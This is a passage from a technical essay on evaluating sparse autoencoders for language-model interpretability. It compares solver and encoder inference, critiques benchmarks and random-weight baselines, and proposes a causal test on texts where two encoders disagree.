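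Mendoza-Smith also tested small ordinary SAEs with the same number of learned dictionary values as the expander versions, and the solver gained only 0.003 to 0.007. But these SAEs had 240 or 816 latents for activations with 2,048 dimensions. With fewer latents than dimensions, a linear map can in principle read every latent without interference, so a solver has little left to correct. We therefore can't infer from this result how much a solver would gain with an ordinary SAE of normal size.

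He did test a normal SAE on a much smaller model, Pythia-70M. Its dictionary had 4,096 columns for 512 dimensions. The solver reduced the relative reconstruction error by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270, with the same dictionary and the same number of active latents. Better inference can evidently improve the reconstruction of a normal SAE too.

However, the solver (orthogonal matching pursuit) is very slow. On one graphics card, it processed 207 tokens per second, while the ordinary SAE's encoder processed about 2.2 million tokens per second. At these speeds, encoding 8 billion activations once would take about 15 months with the solver and about an hour with the encoder. Training a dictionary through the solver would take even longer.

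It is possible to save time by adding several columns per round instead of one. Mendoza-Smith measured the effect on the smallest expander SAE for Pythia-70M, and I have added the share of the full improvement:

| Rounds | Columns added per round | Relative error | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | – | 0.570 | – |
| 1 | 64 | 0.546 | 21% |
| 2 | 32 | 0.513 | 51% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.489 | 72% |
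| 8 | 8 | 0.473 | 87% |
| 64 | 1 | 0.458 | 100% |

With a single round, the solver shares about 82 percent of its chosen latents with the encoder and improves on it mainly by recalculating their strengths. Most of the improvement comes from choosing latents in sequence, so that each choice can depend on the earlier ones.

The first two of the solver's 64 rounds give half of its improvement over the encoder, and the first four give nearly three quarters. Much of the improvement may therefore be within reach of a transformer with only a few blocks left. A round isn't the same as a transformer layer, since it includes an exact refit of all the strengths. Still, the table suggests that an encoder with a few hidden layers could capture much of the benefit.

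### Why the 2026 papers seem to disagree

Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that using a solver with an SAE's dictionary barely helps, while Mendoza-Smith found that it helps a good deal. Both can be right, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues mainly measured the recovery of known features, and Mendoza-Smith mainly measured reconstruction error and loss recovered.

Suppose a model writes "cat" along $a$ and "happy" along $b$, two perpendicular directions of length one. An SAE has learned three wrong columns, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt{2}$. For the activation $3a + b$, a perfect solver finds

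$$3a + b = 2.83 \cdot \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} + 1.41 \cdot \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

The reconstruction is exact, so the loss recovered is 1. If the SAE's encoder had made errors here, the solver would have corrected all of them. But no latent stands for "cat" or "happy", and no inference method could extract them with these columns. Measured reconstruction would improve a lot, while measured recovery would improve little or not at all.

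A solver minimises reconstruction error, so it is almost certain to do well on that measure. Better reconstruction shows that the original encoder was not making the best use of its dictionary, but not that the new codes are closer to the model's features.

The two papers also agree that the dictionary matters more than the encoder. In these experiments, a less restricted SAE with weak inference did better than a heavily restricted one with strong inference. On the same layer of Qwen, an ordinary full-size SAE with its own one-layer encoder recovered 0.983 of the loss, while the smallest expander SAE recovered only 0.901 with the solver. On Llama, the figures were 0.958 and 0.726. The dictionary doesn't explain the whole difference, because the ordinary SAE's encoder also had its own reading directions.

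Loss recovered has another weakness as evidence that the transformer uses a feature. Replacing an activation with zeros does so much damage that almost any sensible reconstruction looks good by comparison. Google DeepMind described an SAE on GPT-2 XL that recovered about 97.5 percent of the loss, although it raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06. The team avoided this measure for deeper models and reported the change in loss instead. A gain of 0.073 in loss recovered may therefore matter more than it seems, but it measures the reconstruction as a whole, not any one latent.

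### Sparse probing and SAEBench

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested whether the codes are useful for classifying text. They took a task from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, which uses eight datasets with labels such as a person's profession, the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news article. For each method, they trained a simple classifier on the codes and measured its accuracy on new texts. These are the averages for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents:

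| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Codes from classical dictionary learning with FISTA | 95.79% |
| Raw activations | 95.62% |
| Codes from a TopK SAE | 94.63% |

The iterative method beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets and made about a fifth fewer errors on average. Its lead over the raw activations was much smaller, and it scored lower than them on two datasets. On the smaller Pythia-70M, it scored 92.38 percent, while the SAE and the raw activations both scored 92.21, a difference of about 14 of the 8,000 test texts (1,000 per dataset).

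The iterative method learned its own dictionary, so its comparison with the SAE tests the dictionary as well as the encoder. The method's success could be due more to the dictionary than to the encoder. The number of active latents could also affect the result. A TopK encoder sets all but a few latents to zero, which can remove information that a classifier would have used. A method that leaves more latents active could therefore score higher without finding better features.

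Codes can't contain information that the raw activations lack, since the solver computes them from those activations. When a linear classifier is more accurate on the codes, the solver has either made the information easier for the classifier to use or removed noise that it would otherwise fit. This is usable information as Xu and colleagues defined it. It may be valuable to someone who wants to classify texts, but the transformer doesn't necessarily perform a computation similar to the solver's.

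A method can do well on a benchmark's few labels and still recover nearly all the other features poorly. In the synthetic experiments, a linear probe trained on the true features separated strong from weak values of feature 1 well even with 10,000 features, but its MCC across all the features fell to 0.07.

DB-KSVD, the classical method of Valentin and colleagues, was also tested on SAEBench, where it roughly matched SAEs. It too changes both the dictionary and the inference, so similar results could hide a gain from one and a loss from the other. Separating the two effects would require running several encoders on each dictionary, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues did with synthetic data. None of the SAEBench results so far covers new combinations of features, on which solvers and trained encoders differed most clearly in the synthetic experiments. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that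 no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language, and they leave building one to future work.

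## How to test whether the model uses an extracted feature

The best evidence for MLP encoders on a real language model is that GPT-4o could explain their latents more accurately. To test whether such a score indicates that the model uses the latents, one can compute it for an untrained transformer.

### Interpretability scores on untrained transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Thomas Heap and colleagues took the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

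| Version | Difference from the ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Trained | none |
| Re-randomised | random weights, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | as above, but with the trained matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back |
| Step 0 | the weights from before training began |
| Control | trained weights, but each token gets a new random vector every time it occurs |

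The TopK SAEs for each version were trained on 100 million tokens and had 64 latents per dimension, with 32 active at a time. For 100 latents from each SAE, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an explanation, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in other examples activated the latent. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect judgment would score 1.

On the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. On the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to 0.5. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for the two. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on ten times as much data for two of the models and got similar results.

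Many latents from the random versions only detect a particular token. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent in layer 12 fires on "trainers" and one in layer 4 on "papers". A random network can produce such latents because a given token always enters it as the same vector. If those vectors are sums of a few feature directions, $x = Dz$, multiplying them by a random matrix $W$ gives $WDz$, also a sum of a few directions. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation. They also suggest that random networks may make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

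Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, and this second measurement did separate the trained models from the random ones. The spread grew with depth in trained models but tended to stay low in random ones. Some latents in trained models were both widely spread and well explained. For example, one in layer 20 fires on the beginnings of many surnames and scored 0.90. In the random models, widely spread latents tended to have poor explanations. The paper therefore leaves open that SAEs find something in trained transformers, and claims only that the average score doesn't show it.

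The score can also be high when the explanation is wrong. For one latent in the trained model, all five examples in the paper's appendix are names that begin with "Kre", such as Kreiger and Kreber. The Llama model's explanation was a prefix "Re" that often indicates repetition or return, and it scored 0.96.

### Removing or adding a direction

In a causal test, one changes the activation $x$ and observes how the output changes. To remove latent $i$, one runs the transformer up to the SAE's layer, replaces $x$ with $x - f_i(x)\,d_i$, and runs the remaining layers. This leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. To add the latent, or steer with it, one replaces $x$ with $x + \alpha d_i$, where $\alpha$ is a chosen strength.

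Let $F$ be a number that the model computes from the activation, such as the logit of a particular word, and let $g(x)$ be its gradient, which gives the sensitivity of $F$ to each coordinate of $x$. For small changes, removing the latent changes $F$ by approximately

$$\Delta F \approx -f_i(x)\,\big(g(x) \cdot d_i\big).$$

The encoder determines only the first factor, and the second depends on the column $d_i$ and the transformer. If the encoder activates the latent on the wrong text, removing the latent subtracts something the feature never contributed, but this still changes the output if the model is sensitive to $d_i$ there. Steering doesn't use the encoder, so it would work equally well if the latent's values were shuffled among the texts.

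These tests are therefore much better evidence about directions than about firing patterns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham and colleagues intervened on the latents of an SAE. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's output was more sensitive to the SAE's directions than to others, such as the principal components, along which activations vary most. This suggests that the dictionary contains directions the model is sensitive to, but it doesn't show that the encoder activates them on the right texts.

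Testing the firing pattern requires removing the *same* amount of the direction $d_i$ from texts where the latent fires and from texts where it doesn't. If the output changes equally in both groups, the latent's values don't indicate where the model uses the direction.

Replacing the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction tests all the decoder columns and latent values together, so a good result doesn't show that the model uses any particular latent. A bad result means that something is missing or wrong.

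### Causal benchmarks with random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained transformer and randomized parts of the SAE instead. One of their baselines has fixed random decoder columns. Another has fixed random reading directions in the encoder, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder columns. In a third, training can change the decoder columns, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

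They tested these SAEs with RAVEL, a benchmark for editing facts. Given "Paris is in France", a researcher trains a mask that selects some of the SAE's latents and copies their values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The score averages the success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others. These are results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B with 160 active latents:

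| SAE | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Columns kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Encoder's reading directions fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Columns fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The SAE with columns near a random start also had an explanation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

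The editing results are less damaging to trained SAEs than they look. An edit that changes nothing gets zero on the first half of the score and full marks on the second, so it should score about 0.5. Compared with that, fixed random columns barely work. The baseline that matches the trained SAE isn't very random, because its columns only have to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. A column can therefore turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. At a later layer of Gemma, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so probably none of the edits worked there.

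The random encoder is more important for the dispute about encoders. Its score of 0.64 is nearly two thirds of the way from 0.5 to the trained SAE's score, even though random directions determine when its latents fire. The mask can select a useful group from 73,728 latents, and training can fit their decoder columns to whatever makes them fire. Editing can therefore succeed even with firing patterns that nobody would call features of the model.

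*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines two other SAEBench measures based on removing latents. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one class, such as a profession, and checks that probes for other classes still work. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a deliberately biased probe and removes the latents associated with the bias to see if this repairs the probe. Both measure the effect on a probe rather than on the model's output, so neither tests whether the model uses the features.

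When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, and Chanin advises against using either. Scores also varied considerably when a test was repeated on the same SAE with different random seeds. With 50 latents removed, the perturbation score averaged 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. The threshold was 0.075 for the half of RAVEL that measures whether the intended fact changes. A small advantage for one encoder on these tests could easily be due to chance.

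Synthetic data let Chanin score the decoder and encoder separately and more cleanly. He scores the decoder columns by their similarity to the true directions, and the encoder by whether each latent fires when its feature is present. In one control, he shuffles a trained SAE's decoder columns among its latents, so the encoder fires exactly as before but the latents write the wrong directions. The same shuffle would be a useful control on a language model, where nobody can score the firing pattern directly.

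### Training on the model's output

Ordinary SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction even of directions that no later layer reads. Braun and colleagues changed the objective. They insert the SAE's reconstruction into the frozen transformer, run the remaining layers and train the SAE to minimise

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_1 .$$

Here $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the model's next-token probabilities with the original activations and with the reconstruction, and the KL divergence measures how much they differ. This loss doesn't require $\hat{x}$ to resemble $x$, so the transformer could reach a similar output through different computations, such as a transformation in a later layer that it normally doesn't use. To make this less likely, a second version of the loss adds the squared error between the original and new activations at every later layer.

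These are three SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that disturb the model about equally:

| Training objective | Active latents per token | Live latents | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the same number of active latents, both new versions raised the model's loss less than 45 percent as much as the standard SAE did. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but Braun and colleagues found that doubling the data or enlarging the dictionary didn't noticeably help the standard SAE. This is good evidence that standard SAEs use many of their latents to represent details that have little effect on the model's output.

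As feared, the SAE trained only on the output also reproduced it by unusual routes, with much larger errors in the later activations. A second run with another random seed learned quite different latents, so many sets of features can evidently produce the same output. With the extra terms, the errors in later layers came close to those of the standard SAE, and different seeds gave similar latents.

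This training tests the dictionary as a whole better than it tests any single latent. It would still favour the false "happy cat" latent, which lowers the L1 penalty without changing the output. An MLP encoder could learn that latent, so the new objective doesn't prevent a stronger encoder from learning features that the transformer doesn't use.

Training the SAE on the model's output also means that the later layers are no longer an independent check, because a good result on the output adds little to what the training loss already showed. One would need other interventions, such as changing one latent at a time.

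### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same two parts as an SAE, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input. If $m(x)$ is the output of an MLP layer, the reconstruction error becomes

$$\lVert m(x) - W_d f(x) - b_d \rVert_2^2 .$$

In a transcoder, a latent's decoder column describes something the layer writes, and its encoder has to detect the inputs on which the layer writes it. This ties the latent's firing pattern to a computation the transformer performs. If a feature is present in $x$ but no neuron in the layer responds to it, an SAE would still need a latent for that feature in order to reconstruct $x$, while a transcoder could ignore it. The model may still use the feature elsewhere, such as in an attention head or a later layer.

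The choice of encoder is also easier to justify here, because a one-layer encoder has as many nonlinear steps as the MLP layer it imitates, while an encoder with a hidden layer would have one more.

Even so, a transcoder matches only the layer's outputs. If one neuron responds to "cat" and another to "happy", an MLP encoder could describe their combined output with a "happy cat" latent and again lower the penalty. The layer's output may also contain directions that nothing later in the model uses. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compares how understandable the two methods' latents are, not whether the model uses them. Korznikov and colleagues note that one could apply their random baselines to transcoders, but they haven't done so.

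### Effects through a dormant pathway

Activation patching replaces part of the model's state on one text with the corresponding part from another text. A researcher can patch a whole activation or only its component along one direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, warns that patching a single direction can change the output through a pathway that is dormant when the model runs normally.

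A two-dimensional example shows how. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for texts about Paris and −1 for texts about Rome, but no later layer reads it. The second coordinate is always 0, although the later layers would respond if it changed. Now patch the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a Paris text into a Rome text. The component along $v$ goes from −0.71 to 0.71, so the activation becomes

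$$(-1,\ 0) + 1.41\,v = (0,\ 1).$$

The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1, although that coordinate carries no information about the city. The first coordinate carries that information but has no effect on the output. This creates the illusion that the model stores the city along $v$ and reads it there. The paper finds that the illusion can also occur when one patches several dimensions at once.

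Defenders of the method can reply that a direction isn't an illusion just because later layers don't read some component of it, since that is true of almost any direction. Suppose the two texts gave $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ instead. The later layers still read only the second coordinate, but that coordinate now encodes the city, so $v$ is a fair description of how the model represents it. Patching each coordinate separately distinguishes this case from the first example, where neither patch has any effect. Here, patching the second coordinate alone has the full effect.

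Training an SAE on reconstruction gives some protection, because a latent with the column $v$ would add to the second coordinate, where the activation is zero, and so increase the reconstruction error. The SAE that Braun and colleagues trained only on the model's output lacks this protection. The risk is also greater when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect than when they choose the direction before the test.

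### Causal tests with flexible maps

Makelov and colleagues' illusion can occur even with a linear direction. Sutter and colleagues show that the problem is worse when the map from activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm can be nonlinear. They prove that any network can then match any algorithm, assuming mainly that different inputs give different activations and that the possible activations can produce every output.

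Roughly, the first assumption lets the map identify the input and attach the variables the algorithm would compute from it. The second ensures that, after a swap, the map can translate back to an activation that produces the output the algorithm would give. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, and the network only turns the chosen activation into an output.

In one task, a network is given two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. With a linear map, the first layer was easier to align with the proposed algorithms than later ones. With more flexible maps, this pattern disappeared, and networks with random weights behaved as predicted on over 80 percent of swaps. The smallest Pythia models can't work out which of two people received something, but Sutter and colleagues could still align them with an algorithm for doing so. Language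 models needed simpler maps for a perfect match as training progressed. Asking how simple a map can be and still work is therefore more informative than asking whether any map works.

Swapping in a latent's value from another input can change the model's answer as expected even if the model doesn't compute the feature. An SAE's linear decoder gives some protection against this, but the encoder still decides how far to move the activation along a decoder column. Suppose a deep encoder has a latent that fires on prime numbers, and adding its decoder column changes the model's answer from "no" to "yes". If the model's input is 91 and we swap in the latent's value for 97, the answer changes to "yes", as it would if the model tested for primes, even if only the encoder does. The reconstruction loss makes such a latent unlikely, but it doesn't restrict an encoder that a researcher trains to make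 swaps succeed.

### A test on the texts where two encoders disagree

A direct test would compare a weak and a strong encoder on texts where only one of them activates a given latent. None of the experiments described so far intervenes on exactly these cases, so the following design is a proposal.

Both encoders should use the same frozen dictionary, because separately trained SAEs learn different latents. One could keep a trained SAE's one-layer encoder and train an MLP encoder for the same dictionary, with the same average number of active latents. For a given latent, the researcher groups new texts by whether both encoders fire, only the MLP encoder fires, only the one-layer encoder fires, or neither fires. The researcher then removes the same amount of the latent's dictionary column from the activation in every group and records how the later layers respond.

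The earlier example with three features in a plane shows why all three groups are necessary. There, a one-layer encoder misses feature 2 in the activation $3d_1 + d_2$, and a stronger encoder finds it. Suppose a later part of the model reads feature 2 in one of three ways. Removing one unit of $d_2$ changes its reading as follows:

| Later reader | $d_2$ (both encoders fire) | $3d_1 + d_2$ (only the strong one fires) | $3d_1$ (neither fires) |
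|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: $d_2 \cdot x$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| One neuron: $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_2 \cdot x)$ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two layers: $\max(0,\ u \cdot x,\ v \cdot x)$ | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The two-layer reader uses the vectors $u$ and $v$ from the earlier example. It responds where the strong encoder fires and not where the feature is absent, so the strong encoder describes it correctly. The single neuron misses the feature, as the weak encoder does. The linear reader responds everywhere, so it doesn't distinguish text with feature 2 from text without it. Someone who tested the linear reader only on text where the encoders disagree would see an effect and wrongly take it as evidence for the strong encoder.

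In a real transformer, many readers contribute at once. If $E$ is the average change in a group, a simple summary is

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{strong only}} - E_{\text{neither}}}{E_{\text{both}} - E_{\text{neither}}} .$$

$R$ is 1 for the two-layer reader and 0 for the single neuron. For the linear reader, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the test can't be used to choose between the encoders. Measuring logits is better than measuring KL divergence because it keeps the sign of each change. The researcher should choose the relevant words using one set of texts where both encoders fire, then measure their logits on other texts. The groups should also match in their tokens and, as far as possible, in their other active latents. Otherwise $R$ may reflect the context instead of the disputed feature.

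A high $R$ could still come from a false latent. Suppose the activation is $a + b$ for a happy cat, and the strong encoder describes it with one "happy cat" latent where the weak encoder uses "cat" and "happy". Removing the false latent removes both features, so it affects any neuron that responds to either one. To test whether the model uses the combination, one can remove the weak encoder's two latents separately and then together. If two neurons respond to the two features independently, removing "cat" lowers their total by 1, removing "happy" lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 2. A neuron that responds to the combination, such as one that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a \cdot x + b \cdot x - 1)$, falls from 1 to 0 in all three cases, so removing both has less effect than the sum of the separate removals. The rescaling steps in a transformer also produce small differences between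 the joint effect and this sum, so one would have to compare the difference for "cat" and "happy" with the differences for unrelated pairs of latents.

The random controls are as important as the main measurement. One should repeat the removals with random directions, preferably drawn to vary as the activations do, because a uniformly random direction may mostly point where activations hardly vary. Korznikov and colleagues sampled some of their baselines this way. Shuffling the "strong only" label among texts with the same tokens would show how large $R$ becomes when the firing pattern carries no information.

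The same procedure should be run on a transformer with random weights, with an SAE and both encoders trained on its activations. Heap and colleagues note that loss recovered is not meaningful for such a model, because its predictions are very poor with or without the SAE. But its logits still respond to interventions, so $R$ can still be measured. Random neurons also have thresholds, and some may happen to respond where the strong encoder fires. Only the amount by which $R$ in the trained transformer exceeds $R$ in the random one is evidence of something the trained transformer learned.

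The effects will probably be small, since encoders differ most on weak activations. The test therefore needs many latents and several training runs. In Chanin's comparison of four similar SAEs, a different SAE scored best with each of three training seeds on several benchmarks.

Researchers could also measure $R$ separately after each later block, using the neurons that respond when both encoders fire. If $R$ is near 0 in the next MLP layer and close to 1 three blocks later, the model takes several steps to recover the feature. This is the assumption behind matching the encoder to the remaining layers. If $R$ stays near 0 through to the output, the strong encoder has found something in those activations that the model doesn't separately use.
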